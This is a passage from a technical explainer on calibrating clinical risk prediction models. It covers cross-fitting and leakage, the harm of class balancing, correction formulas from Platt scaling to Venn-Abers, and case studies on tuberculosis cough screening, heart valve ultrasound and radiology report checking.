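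Any step that uses the outcomes must draw only on the training folds. If a developer picks the ten most promising of 1,000 biomarkers using all the patients, the outcomes in the tenth fold have already influenced the model that predicts them. Phillips and colleagues ask developers to repeat such screening in every training fold. The method in *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (Garcia, Noriega de la Colina and colleagues, 2026) turns measurements such as blood glucose into yes-or-no indicators and chooses each cutoff from the training folds alone.

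### When the second-level model already calibrates

Let L₁ to L_k be the log-odds of the out-of-fold predictions from k base models. A logistic second-level model estimates the frequency of the event, q, as

ln(q/(1 − q)) = α + β₁L₁ + … + β_kL_k.

With one base model, this is the equation for the calibration intercept and slope. A logistic second-level model therefore combines the base models and calibrates the result. Fitting another logistic calibrator to its predictions on the same data changes nothing, because the intercept is already 0 and the slope already 1.

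Van der Laan and colleagues suggest, as one option, combining the base models' predictions with 1/(1 + exp(−αz)), where z holds the predictions and there is no intercept. If the predictions are probabilities, a patient whom every base model puts at 0% would get an estimate of 50%. Using log-odds and adding an intercept avoids this.

Several common designs still need a separate calibrator. Many developers restrict the second level to a weighted average, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. If two base models give 20% and 30% to patients whose true risk is 10%, no such average can fall below 20%. Averaging can also keep estimates too far from 0 and 1. The scikit-learn guide explains that random forests, which average many decision trees, rarely give probabilities near 0 or 1 because almost all the trees would have to make the same prediction.

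A flexible second-level model, such as a set of decision trees, can overfit the out-of-fold predictions, so its predictions on its training data are again too extreme. A logistic model can be too rigid, because it can only correct errors that are linear on the log-odds scale.

### Three ways to divide 2,000 patients

Suppose a hospital has 2,000 patients, of whom 200 have the event. The rarer outcome limits how much a model can learn, so Phillips and colleagues define the effective sample size as five times the number of patients with that outcome, or the total number of patients if that is smaller. Here it is 1,000. *Practical considerations for variable screening in the super learner* (2023), which follows their advice, uses 20 folds for sample sizes up to 500 and 10 for larger ones.

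The table compares three designs with ten folds each. The shared design uses one set of out-of-fold predictions both to combine the models and to calibrate the result. The separate design reserves some patients for fitting the calibrator. Nested cross-validation runs the whole procedure five times, each time testing it on a different fifth of the patients. Event counts are in brackets.

| | Shared predictions | Separate calibration set | Nested cross-validation |
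|---|---|---|---|
| Patients for testing | 500 (50) | 500 (50) | 2,000 (200), in five groups of 400 |
| Patients for fitting the calibrator | 1,500 (150) | 400 (40) | 1,600 (160) in each round |
| Patients behind each out-of-fold prediction | 1,350 (135) | 990 (99) | 1,440 (144) |
| Patients behind the refitted base models | 1,500 (150) | 1,100 (110) | 1,600 (160) in each round, 2,000 (200) at the end |
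| Training runs per base model | 11 | 11 | 66 |

#### Shared predictions

This design holds back the fewest patients, since all 1,500 outside the test set contribute to every step. The risk is leakage, where information about a patient's outcome reaches a step that should not have it. The base models never trained on the patients they predict, but the second-level model did use those patients' outcomes, so its scores for them can look too good. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the remedy of leaving the same patients out when training both the base models and the second-level model. The developer cross-fits the second-level model too and gives the calibrator only the scores for patients that model has not used.

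Out-of-fold predictions are still not independent of one another. When patients A and B are in different folds, A's prediction comes from a model trained on B's outcome, and B's from a model trained on A's. *Calibration Strategies for Robust Causal Estimation* (2025) notes that calibrating all such predictions together gives the data a complex dependence structure. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves a result for cross-fitted calibration error but warns that it does not cover a single calibrator made by combining those from different folds. With a two-parameter calibrator and 150 events, this dependence probably has little practical effect.

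Refitting creates a mismatch because the calibrator was fitted to predictions from models trained on 1,350 patients, but the hospital will use models trained on 1,500. The refitted models should overfit slightly less, so the calibrator may pull their estimates a little too far towards the prevalence. Using more folds reduces the mismatch, because each of the first models is then trained on more patients. With three folds, each would have been trained on only 1,000.

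By default, scikit-learn avoids it by keeping the ten fold models, fitting a calibrator to each and averaging their estimates. Each calibrator then depends on a single fold, which here has 150 patients and 15 events. *Better Classifier Calibration for Small Data Sets* (2020) describes an option for random forests that takes less computation. Each tree trains on a random sample of patients, so the trees that did not train on a patient can supply that patient's prediction without extra training.

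#### A separate calibration set

This design is the easiest to check because the calibrator corrects the same model that the hospital will use, with outcomes that no earlier step has used. However, the base models never learn from the 400 patients held back. Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023) warn in *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* that splitting the data can reduce both a model's accuracy and the precision of its validation when the outcome is rare, as in their study of suicide risk.

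Forty events is also a small number for fitting the calibrator. If every patient's true risk were about 10% and the calibrator estimated only an intercept, chance alone could shift a correct 10% prediction to anywhere from 7.4% to 13.3%. With the 1,500 patients of the shared design, the range would be 8.6% to 11.6%. The ranges are wider when risks vary between patients or the calibrator has more parameters. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of calibration methods, notes that held-out sets are usually small, so calibrators have to be simple. *Binary Classifier Calibration* suggests that about 1,000 cases are enough, which would be half of this dataset.

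Some developers recover the 400 patients by refitting the base models on all 1,500 once the calibrator is ready. The calibrator was fitted to predictions from the earlier models, however, so anyone who refits should at least draw the calibration plot afterwards. *TabBioMed* (2026) draws such plots in a benchmark of biomedical prediction models, and its example uses 1,812 test patients.

#### Nested cross-validation

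With out-of-fold predictions, every patient is in the test set once, so calibration is measured on 200 events instead of 50. For a well-calibrated model, the confidence interval for the O:E ratio would run from about 0.88 to 1.14, compared with 0.77 to 1.30 for a test set of 500.

*External validation* found a similar but smaller advantage for ordinary cross-validation. In simulations of 500 lymphoma patients, cross-validation gave an average AUROC of 0.71 (standard deviation 0.06), and holding out 100 patients gave 0.70 (standard deviation 0.07).

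The design takes more computing time, requiring 66 training runs per base model. It also tests the procedure for building a model rather than the final model. The developer builds and tests five models, then builds a sixth on all 2,000 patients without testing it. The test results apply to the sixth model only if the developer builds it in exactly the same way. Leakage can occur if the developer sees the test results, changes the procedure and runs it again on the same patients.

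For 2,000 patients, a sensible choice is to evaluate the procedure with nested cross-validation and build the final model on all patients, using the shared design with a simple calibrator. With 20,000 patients, a separate calibration set of the same proportion would include 400 events, and its simplicity would justify keeping those patients out of model training.

### Patients, sites, dates and prevalence

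A random split treats every record as independent. If 1,000 patients have two scans each, it will often put one of a patient's scans in training and the other in the test set, and a flexible model can then score well by recognising the patient. Phillips and colleagues advise assigning all of a patient's records to the same fold and counting patients, not records, as the sample size.

The same problem arises when patients from one hospital fall in several folds. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a practical guide to correcting a model's confidence scores, recommends five-fold cross-fitting for measuring a calibrator's error, but notes that this is only a check within one pool of data, because items from the same source sit on both sides of every split. If the 2,000 patients came from five hospitals, the developer could make each hospital an outer fold. Each fold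 would then test the estimates on a hospital that supplied no training data.

Dates matter because a clinic always uses a model on patients who come after those in the training set. Suppose the prevalence rose from 8% to 12% while the hospital collected its data. A random split gives every part a prevalence of about 10%, which hides the change. A time-ordered split uses the earliest 1,100 patients for training, the next 400 for calibration and the latest 500 for testing, so the change appears as underestimated risk in the test set. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* reviewed 119 studies and found that 54 had split their data, 39 of them at random and 13 by time.

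Each fold should have the same prevalence as the whole dataset. With random assignment, a fold of 150 patients could have 8 events or 22. Stratified splitting, which assigns patients with and without the event separately, gives each fold 15 events.

Some developers balance the data by adding repeated or synthetic patients with the event until they make up half the training set. At a prevalence of 10%, this multiplies the predicted odds by nine, so a 10% risk appears as 50% and a 2% risk as about 16%. A calibrator can correct this only if the patients used to fit it have the real prevalence, so developers must balance only the training folds.

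### Tuberculosis and the sound of a cough

Kafentzis and Selisios (2026) split their data carefully in *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio*. Their dataset has 9,772 coughs from 1,105 adults at clinics in seven countries, and 295 of the adults had tuberculosis. They trained a logistic regression and CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, first on the sound alone and then on the sound plus clinical information such as age, weight loss and fever.

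They used nested cross-validation with ten outer and five inner folds, and kept all of a person's coughs together. In each outer round they set aside one tenth of the people for testing and another group for choosing the decision threshold. With the remaining people, they:

- chose the model's settings by five-fold cross-validation
- collected out-of-fold predictions
- fitted a calibrator to them by isotonic regression, which allows any correction that never reverses the patients' order
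- refitted the model on all the remaining people.

The held-out threshold group also served for conformal prediction, a method of flagging uncertain cases.

The table gives the average results per person across the ten test folds.

| Model | AUROC | Brier score before | Brier score after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, sound only | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
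| CatBoost, sound only | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Logistic regression, sound and clinical | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| CatBoost, sound and clinical | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

At a prevalence of 27%, giving everyone the prevalence as their estimate yields a Brier score of 0.196. Before correction, the logistic regression on sound alone did worse. One likely reason is that its settings could include extra weight for people with tuberculosis, which raises every estimate, as balancing the data does. Kafentzis and Selisios chose the settings by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The calibrator removed much of the error, and the improvement is credible because they fitted the calibrator without using the test folds.

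The remaining ECE of about 0.10 is harder to interpret. Each test fold has about 110 people, so the ten bins used to compute the ECE hold about 11 people each. By a rough calculation, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of 0.09 or 0.10 with bins that small. The corrected models may be nearly calibrated, but the test folds are too small to confirm it.

One error probably remains. Kafentzis and Selisios appear to have fitted the calibrator to single coughs and then averaged each person's corrected estimates. People with tuberculosis supplied more coughs each (10.1 on average, compared with 8.6), so they made up 27% of the people but supplied 30% of the coughs. A calibrator that matches the 30% rate among coughs would therefore overestimate the average person's risk by roughly 3 percentage points. Weighting each person equally when fitting the calibrator would avoid this.

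Kafentzis and Selisios chose their thresholds by the Youden index, so the thresholds were close to the prevalence, averaging between 0.29 and 0.33 per person. A screening clinic would probably want lower ones.

Kafentzis and Selisios also compare their results with an earlier study of the same 9,772 coughs, which reported a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.96. That study used a single random split and did not report whether it kept each person's coughs on the same side. When Kafentzis and Selisios did so, CatBoost on sound alone reached a sensitivity of 0.69 and a specificity of 0.58. The studies used different models, so the gap does not prove leakage, but leakage would be a natural explanation for a gap this large. Kafentzis and Selisios did not split by country, so their results do not show how the estimates would perform in a country outside the seven in their data.

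### A heart valve model with an ECE of 0.151

A small dataset can undermine even a careful design. *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (Nikolaidis, Sachpekidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that looks in ultrasound videos for a heart defect in which the aortic valve has two flaps instead of three. The study included 90 patients from one Greek hospital, 48 of whom had the defect.

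Each of three outer rounds used 60 patients for training and 30 for testing. The researchers split the 60 into three inner folds, trained five video networks on 40 patients at a time and predicted the other 20. Five second-level models combined the networks' out-of-fold predictions, and the researchers averaged the five models' outputs. They then ran another round of cross-fitting so the logistic calibrator received scores only for patients the second-level models had not been trained on. Finally, they refitted the networks on all 60 patients and tested the system on the other 30.

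The system had an accuracy of 0.894, an AUROC of 0.849, a Brier score of 0.149 and, after correction, an ECE of 0.151. Nikolaidis and colleagues call the system well calibrated, but that ECE is an average gap of 15 percentage points between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

The two scores are nearly equal, but they are consistent with each other. Gaps of this size, once squared, account for only about 0.024 of the 0.149 Brier score. Predicting the prevalence for every patient would score 0.249. The system does better mainly because it separates the two groups of patients well.

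Chance could explain most of the ECE. The researchers calculated it separately for each test fold, dividing 30 patients into five bins of about six. If the bins had true risks of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% and the model gave exactly those estimates, the ECE would still average 0.13. The values for the three folds were 0.105, 0.183 and 0.166, which are compatible with both a calibrated model and a poorly calibrated one. Pooling all 90 patients before binning would have lowered the value expected from chance to about 0.08.

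The reported standard deviation of the Brier score is only 0.001, but it comes from repeating the training ten times on the same splits. It leaves out the much larger uncertainty from testing only 90 patients.

There are also reasons to suspect real miscalibration. The calibrator learned from only 60 patients. It learned to correct a system whose networks had trained on 40 patients, but the researchers then replaced those networks with ones trained on 60.

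Validation data may also have leaked into the predictions. The researchers stopped training each network when its performance on the inner validation patients stopped improving, and these seem to be the same patients whose out-of-fold predictions they collected. If so, those predictions were slightly too good, and the calibrator would have corrected too little.

A plain yes-or-no label with the reported sensitivity and precision would have an AUROC of about 0.90, but the system's probabilities reached only 0.849. Either the probabilities from different folds were on different scales, or the system was very confident about some of the patients it got wrong. The average decision thresholds for the three folds were 0.19, 0.33 and 0.43, which suggests different scales. However, the researchers chose the thresholds to maximise F1 on 60 patients at a time, so chance could also have shifted them.

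Prevalence matters more than any of this for the proposed use, which is screening by non-specialists. In the study, 53% of patients had the defect, compared with 1% to 2% of the general population. The calibrator was fitted to the study's patients, so its estimates reflect their prevalence. If valves with the defect look the same in both groups, and so do valves without it, a person in the general population given an estimate of 80% would have a true risk of about 3% to 7%.

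## Choosing and fitting the correction

A calibrator can only correct errors that its formula can describe. Some formulas shift every estimate in the same direction, and others pull extreme estimates towards the middle. A few can follow almost any pattern but need data from far more patients. A developer who knows how a model's raw scores are wrong can pick the simplest formula that corrects those errors.

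### Trees and neural networks

A boosted model adds up many decision trees and trains each one to reduce the mistakes of those before it. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2012), in *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, tested the boosting algorithm AdaBoost on eight problems, two of them medical. As they added trees, the scores moved away from 0 and 1 towards the middle, so low scores were too high and high scores too low. When they instead trained full-sized trees to minimise log loss, low scores were too low and high scores too high. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what happened. A model that separates its training cases perfectly can keep lowering its log loss by pushing its scores towards 0 and 1.

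Current boosting tools mostly minimise log loss, and careful tuning limits miscalibration. In *The crucial role of machine learning models in predicting current childhood asthma*, an XGBoost model had a calibration slope of 0.973 and an intercept of −0.028 on 2,808 test cases.

Random forests tend to give scores that are too far from 0 and 1 because they average many trees. *Confidence-gated temporal voting for EMG-based prosthetic arm control* reports an ECE of 0.147 for a forest that recognises intended arm movements from muscle signals. But *Integrating Machine Learning in Clinical Practice*, a study of lung nodules on PET/CT scans, describes a random forest whose scores were often too close to 0 or 1.

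Neural networks that classify images are often overconfident. *CalArena* compared correction methods on nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset, including 13 two-class image tasks such as reading breast ultrasound scans. On those 13, fewer than 20% of the corrected versions had a worse Brier score than the uncorrected networks. On 832 combinations of conventional models and tabular data, about half of the corrected versions had a worse score than the uncorrected models. The type of model is therefore a weak guide to the calibration error, so a developer should draw the calibration plot on held-out patients before choosing a correction formula.

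### Language models

A language model can express a risk as a phrase, as a number in its answer, or through the probabilities it assigns to the next word.

Risks expressed in words are the hardest to correct. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that language models attach higher probabilities than people do to expressions of likelihood, and that asking the models to explain themselves does not reliably fix this. If a model uses "unlikely" to mean 25% and a patient takes it to mean 15%, the patient will underestimate the risk. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested models that put predicted risks into words and found their wording consistent but miscalibrated. A hospital can therefore lose the calibration of a good estimate by asking a language model to put it into words.

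A stated number is easier to check, but language models tend to repeat a few round values, so many patients get the same estimate. *TRIAGE* (2026), which predicts risk from hospital records, cites a 2024 comparison of six open models on five medical datasets, in which stated numbers ranked patients worse than next-word probabilities did, especially with small models and unbalanced data. Further training does not easily help, because hospital records contain outcomes, not true probabilities. A model trained to state the outcome as its number would learn to give only extreme values.

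*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) shows how to obtain a score from next-word probabilities. The researchers told each model to answer HIGH or LOW, then added up the probabilities of every spelling of HIGH to get q_H and of every spelling of LOW to get q_L. The score is ln(q_H/q_L).

If q_H is 0.7, HIGH is the model's more likely answer, but that does not mean 70% of such patients have the event. The prompt may not even specify how large a risk counts as high. The score is still useful because a developer can fit a calibrator to it, as with any other raw score. A new prompt or model version could change the scale, so the developer should recheck the fit after either change. Such checks seem uncommon. According to *CURA* (2026), calibration gets little attention in the vast majority of studies that predict clinical risk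 with language models.

### Models trained on balanced data

The rarer the event, the more balancing the training data inflates risk estimates. At prevalence π, balancing multiplies the predicted odds by about (1 − π)/π, which is 9 at a prevalence of 10% and 99 at 1%. Discarding patients without the event has the same effect as adding repeated or synthetic patients with it.

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, confirmed this for logistic regression. They simulated 24 scenarios 2,000 times each and tested every model on 100,000 new cases. Without balancing, the median calibration intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03. With it, they were −0.7 or lower at a prevalence of 30%, −2.1 or lower at 10% and −4.5 or lower at 1%. The formula predicts about −0.8, −2.2 and −4.6. Balancing never improved the median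 AUROC.

Models for ovarian cancer were built using data from 2,695 premenopausal women, 19% of whom had a malignant tumour, and tested on 674 others. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without balancing. The calibration intercept was 0.06 without balancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it, so when a balanced model displayed a risk of 30%, the true risk was about 9% or 10%. At thresholds of 30% and above, using the balanced models was worse than treating no one.

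Developers usually balance the data because a model of a rare event finds few cases at the default threshold of 50%. In the ovarian data, the plain model found only 31% of cancers at that threshold. Lowering the threshold to 19% gave about the same sensitivity and specificity as balancing the data and left the probabilities correct.

In the simulations, re-estimating the intercept on the original data brought the medians back to between −0.07 and 0.03. It could not correct the overly extreme estimates caused by repeating patients or adding synthetic ones, or the lower AUROC that often resulted from discarding patients. The simulations covered only logistic regression, but *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* summarises work by Welvaars and colleagues in which balanced machine learning models also often overpredicted events.

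### Formulas with one to three parameters

The simplest correction is the intercept-only update, which adds the calibration intercept, α, to the log-odds of every estimate. It has one parameter and suits a model whose only fault is a constant shift in the log-odds, for example after class balancing in training or a change in prevalence.

Temperature scaling also has one parameter, T:

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) / T.

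Temperature scaling divides the model's log-odds by a constant, T. Values of T above 1 move estimates towards 50%, and values below 1 move them away, but an estimate of exactly 50% never changes. If balancing the training data has made a true risk of 10% look like 50%, no value of T can correct it. The method is better suited to image classifiers with many classes, where it leaves the top choice unchanged.

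Logistic recalibration, often called Platt scaling, uses the equation for the calibration intercept and slope as a correction, so it has two parameters:

ln(q/(1 − q)) = α + β ln(p/(1 − p)).

John Platt devised the original version in 1999 for support vector machines. Their raw scores can be any number, so he used the score itself in place of the log-odds. To limit overfitting, he also replaced the outcomes 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme targets. With 40 events among 400 patients, the targets are 0.976 and 0.003.

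Beta calibration has three parameters:

ln(q/(1 − q)) = a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c.

For low risks the correction depends mostly on a, and for high risks mostly on b, so it can correct one end of the scale while leaving the other mostly unchanged. With a = b it becomes logistic recalibration, and if c = 0 too, it becomes temperature scaling, as *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) notes. According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), the correction's main limitation is that it cannot produce more complicated shapes.

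Developers usually fit all four by minimising log loss on the calibration patients. The table applies each formula to the same raw scores.

| Raw score | Intercept-only (α = −0.5) | Temperature (T = 1.67) | Logistic (α = −0.5, β = 0.6) | Beta (a = 1, b = 0.4, c = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 21% | 14% | 9.4% |
| 50% | 38% | 50% | 38% | 40% |
| 95% | 92% | 85% | 78% | 76% |

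The logistic correction multiplies the log-odds of a raw score by 0.6 and subtracts 0.5. A raw score of 95% has log-odds of 2.94, which the correction changes to 1.27, a risk of 78%. The correction raises scores below about 22% and lowers those above it. A raw score of 5.6% becomes 10%, so every patient with a raw score between 5.6% and 10% crosses a 10% threshold. These patients have corrected risks between 10% and 14%, but a clinic using the raw scores would have done nothing for them.

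### Isotonic regression on ten patients

Isotonic regression assumes only that the true risk never falls as the raw score rises. Among all corrections that satisfy this rule, it finds the one with the lowest Brier score on the calibration patients. The usual algorithm, pooling adjacent violators, sorts patients by raw score and starts with each patient as a separate group, using the patient's outcome as the estimate. Whenever a group has a lower estimate than the group before it, the algorithm merges the two and gives everyone in them their average outcome as the new estimate.

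| Patient | Raw score | Event | After merging 3–4 and 5–6 | After adding 7 to 5–6 | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 4% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 7% | 1 | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 4 | 11% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 5 | 18% | 1 | 50% | 33% | 40% |
| 6 | 30% | 0 | 50% | 33% | 40% |
| 7 | 45% | 0 | 0% | 33% | 40% |
| 8 | 60% | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 80% | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
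| 10 | 95% | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Patient 3 had the event and patient 4 did not, so the algorithm merges them at 50%, and it does the same with patients 5 and 6. Patient 7 did not have the event and joins patients 5 and 6, which lowers their average to 33%. That is below the 50% for patients 3 and 4, so the algorithm merges all five at 2/5, or 40%.

The Brier score on these ten patients falls from 0.205 to 0.120, but much of that improvement is overfitting. If patient 3 had not had the event, patients 3 and 4 would both have a corrected risk of 0% instead of 40%. A risk of exactly 0% or 100% is also hard to justify from two or three patients.

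Isotonic regression has no fixed number of parameters because the data determine the number of steps. It never reverses the order of two patients, but it creates ties, which usually lower the AUROC slightly on new patients. Centred isotonic regression avoids most ties by joining the middles of the steps with straight lines, and it did better than the standard version in *CalArena*.

### Venn-Abers prediction

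Venn-Abers prediction fits isotonic regression twice for each new patient. One fit adds the patient to the calibration set as if the event had not happened, which gives an estimate p₀. The other adds the patient as if it had happened, which gives p₁.

Suppose a new patient has a raw score of 5%, between patients 2 and 3 in the table. Assuming the event did not happen, p₀ is 0%. Assuming it did, the algorithm merges the new patient with patients 3 to 7, and three of these six people have the event, so p₁ is 50%. The wide gap shows that ten patients provide almost no information about a risk near 5%. Ordinary isotonic regression with straight-line interpolation would give a single estimate of 13%.

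Developers who need one number usually combine the two estimates as p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁), which gives 33% here. A patient with a raw score of 97% would have estimates of 75% and 100%, which combine to 80%, compared with 100% from isotonic regression.

*Venn-Abers predictors* (2012) proves a validity guarantee that the other methods lack. The method gives each patient two risk estimates, one for each possible outcome. If new patients come from the same population as the calibration patients, the estimate that matches the patient's actual outcome is calibrated. Nobody knows in advance which estimate that is, so the guarantee applies to the pair and not to the single number that combines them. *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) introduces faster versions, including one that uses cross-validation folds.

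| Method | Parameters | Errors it can repair | Ranking | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept-only update | 1 | Odds wrong by the same factor for everyone | Kept | Least |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | Scores too extreme or too timid around 50% | Kept | Least |
| Logistic recalibration | 2 | Both of the above | Kept if β is positive | Little |
| Beta calibration | 3 | Different errors at low and high risks | Kept if a and b are positive | Somewhat more |
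| Isotonic regression | Not fixed | Any pattern in which risk rises with the score | Ties, no reversals | About 2,000 cases or more |
| Venn-Abers | Not fixed | Same as isotonic regression | Ties, no reversals | Similar, but a wide gap warns of too little |

### Comparisons of the methods

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana varied the calibration set for boosted trees from 32 to 8,192 cases. Calibration improved on the raw scores even with very small sets. Below about 2,000 cases, Platt scaling gave lower squared error than isotonic regression, which overfitted. That threshold is only a rough guide for medicine, where 2,000 patients may include few events.

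The next table gives Brier scores from four studies.

| Task and model | Raw | Logistic | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymphoma recurrence, naive Bayes | 0.212 | 0.189 | 0.208 |
| Lymphoma recurrence, random forest | 0.201 | 0.192 | 0.201 |
| Lymphoma recurrence, logistic regression | 0.188 | 0.189 | 0.204 |
| Brain tumour or treatment effect on MRI | 0.229 | 0.132 | 0.127 |
| Arm movements, random forest | 0.281 | 0.243 | 0.246 |
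| Radiology report errors, Jev | 0.127 | 0.106 | 0.103 |

The lymphoma figures are from *Probability calibration-based prediction of recurrence rate*. Naive Bayes, which wrongly treats the predictors as unrelated to one another, gained most from Platt scaling. Logistic regression was already well calibrated, and both corrections made it worse.

In the brain tumour study, *Calibrated and explainable multiparametric MRI radiomics*, isotonic regression had a better Brier score than Platt scaling but lowered the AUROC from 0.887 to 0.871. Its log loss was also worse (0.611 against 0.407), which suggests that it gave a few patients extreme and wrong estimates.

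*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) is a much larger comparison, covering 21 types of model and five corrections on a public collection of tabular datasets. On average, Venn-Abers reduced log loss by 14.2%, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%, while isotonic regression slightly increased it. Beta calibration helped in 67% of cases and Platt scaling in half. The strongest models, such as CatBoost, seldom benefited. Where results got worse, the smaller training set may be part of the reason, since the researchers took the calibration cases out of the training data.

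*CalArena* reports a similar result for beta calibration, but on tabular data Venn-Abers barely improved on the uncorrected models. *CalArena* counts how often a method beats the others on the Brier score, whereas Manokhin and Grønhaug average log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Their averages also include weak models that make many such mistakes. Venn-Abers is good at making those predictions less confident, so it probably helps most with badly overconfident models and adds little to good ones.

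The studies also disagree about Platt scaling, possibly because the form of the input differs. CalArena tested a version that uses the probability p instead of its log-odds, as scikit-learn does. This version often made models worse, whereas the log-odds version was among the three best methods overall. A formula based on p distorts even perfectly calibrated estimates. If it is right at 10% and 50%, it changes a correct 2% to 6.7% and a correct 30% to 25%. This might also explain why, in the asthma study, Platt scaling raised XGBoost's ECE from 0.0145 to 0.0238 while isotonic regression lowered it to 0.0123.

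### Errors in radiology reports

*Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, the decision model from the triage study, on sentences from chest X-ray reports. Of these sentences, 44.7% had been altered, for example by changing "left" to "right", and Jev had to judge whether the original report supported each one. The researchers fitted logistic and isotonic corrections on 9,562 examples and tested them on 9,951 others. No patient study appeared in both sets.

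| Model | Correction | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | None | 0.1235 | 0.1269 | 0.8858 |
| Jev | Logistic | 0.0129 | 0.1061 | 0.8858 |
| Jev | Isotonic | 0.0077 | 0.1034 | 0.8858 |
| Open language model | None | 0.1072 | 0.1224 | 0.8938 |
| Open language model | Logistic | 0.0185 | 0.1115 | 0.8938 |
| Open language model | Isotonic | 0.0063 | 0.1064 | 0.8937 |

With this many examples, isotonic regression did best for both models, though logistic recalibration achieved most of the gain in ECE.

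The raw scores were extreme. Jev gave 12,377 of the 19,513 sentences an error probability below 10%, averaging 0.4%, but 16.7% of them contained an error. Most of these missed errors were probably typos, wrong homophones and repeated phrases, which rarely change what a report supports. Jev gave nearly 1,600 sentences with errors of these kinds a probability below 50%. The corrections therefore fitted the scores to the benchmark's definition of an error and its mix of error types. For a hospital that cared only about medical errors, the corrected probabilities would be too high, and it would need to fit its own correction. Because the experiment scored sentences rather than patients' risks, it is evidence only about the methods and doesn't validate any clinical prediction.

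### Choosing without the test set

The brain tumour study kept Platt scaling partly because isotonic regression had lowered the AUROC on the test patients. The test set was too small to show which method was better, as the confidence intervals for the two Brier scores were 0.071 to 0.203 and 0.071 to 0.191. Choosing between only two methods on the test set probably biased the results little, but a developer who tries a dozen corrections there and reports the best will overstate its performance.

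The choice should use only the calibration patients. With 1,500 out-of-fold predictions and 150 events, a developer can proceed as follows:

1. List a few candidates before looking at the results, including no correction at all.
2. Cross-fit each candidate in five folds, so that every patient has a corrected estimate from each.
3. Compare the candidates by Brier score or log loss, and by net benefit across the agreed range of thresholds.
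4. Choose the simplest candidate whose result is within chance of the best, and refit it on all 1,500 patients.
5. Apply it once to the test set.

The ECE is a poor criterion for step 3. In *CalArena*, methods that sort scores into bins did well on the ECE but often worsened the Brier score. Log loss needs care because one wrong estimate of exactly 0% makes it infinite. *From No-Show Prediction to Operational Action*, a study of missed dental appointments, restricted estimates to between 0.0001% and 99.9999% before taking log-odds. Its main analysis used logistic recalibration, chosen because it is simple and keeps the ranking, and fitted on two months of separate data. Choosing a method for such reasons before seeing any results is sensible when there are too few events to compare methods.

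Mishra and colleagues suggest a further check for models with one important threshold. The developer fixes the harm-to-benefit ratio, tries every cutoff on the raw score and plots the net benefit. The highest point on the plot estimates the maximum net benefit that any order-preserving correction could achieve. If logistic recalibration comes within one standard error of that maximum, more elaborate methods are probably not worth trying. Otherwise, the developer can refit the logistic formula with more weight on patients whose risk is near the threshold. This improves accuracy where decisions change, but it effectively uses fewer patients, so the fitted parameters are less certain.

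### Does a correction add any information?

A correction uses only the model's score, so it cannot distinguish between two patients with the same score. As *CalArena* points out, it can improve the reliability part of the Brier score but not its resolution. The AUROC in the radiology study accordingly stayed at 0.8858. In Manokhin and Grønhaug, every method changed the AUROC by less than one percentage point on average.

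Correction can still help despite this objection, because the calibration patients' outcomes show how often the event happens at each score, which the raw scores alone do not. In the hypothetical clinic, the model that divided every risk by five led to no biopsies at a 10% threshold. Multiplying its estimates by five would lead to biopsies that find 125 of the 145 cancers, without changing the ranking.

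For a single decision, lowering the cutoff on the raw scores works as well as correcting them. With the logistic correction above, acting at a raw score of 5.6% selects the same patients as acting at a corrected risk of 10%. But the clinic needs held-out outcomes to find that cutoff, and it would need another cutoff for each patient or doctor with a different threshold. The raw score would also still be the wrong number to tell a patient.

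## Checking reliability in borderline cases

Even a well-chosen correction leaves some patients with estimates close to the decision threshold. At a 10% threshold, a gynaecologist refers a woman whose corrected estimate is 11% but would not refer her if it were 9%. She is a borderline case because a plausible error in her estimate would change whether the gynaecologist refers her.

### Three meanings of "borderline"

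Doctors and developers also call a patient borderline when the estimate is close to 50%, or when experts disagree about the diagnosis. A patient can meet one of these three definitions without meeting the others, as three hypothetical women with ovarian tumours illustrate.

| Estimated risk | Two specialists looking at the scan | Decision at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | Both think the tumour is probably benign | Refer, but an error of 2 percentage points would reverse this |
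| 50% | Both are unsure | Refer, even if the true risk is 30% |
| 3% | One thinks it is benign, the other malignant | Do not refer, unless the estimate is 7 points too low |

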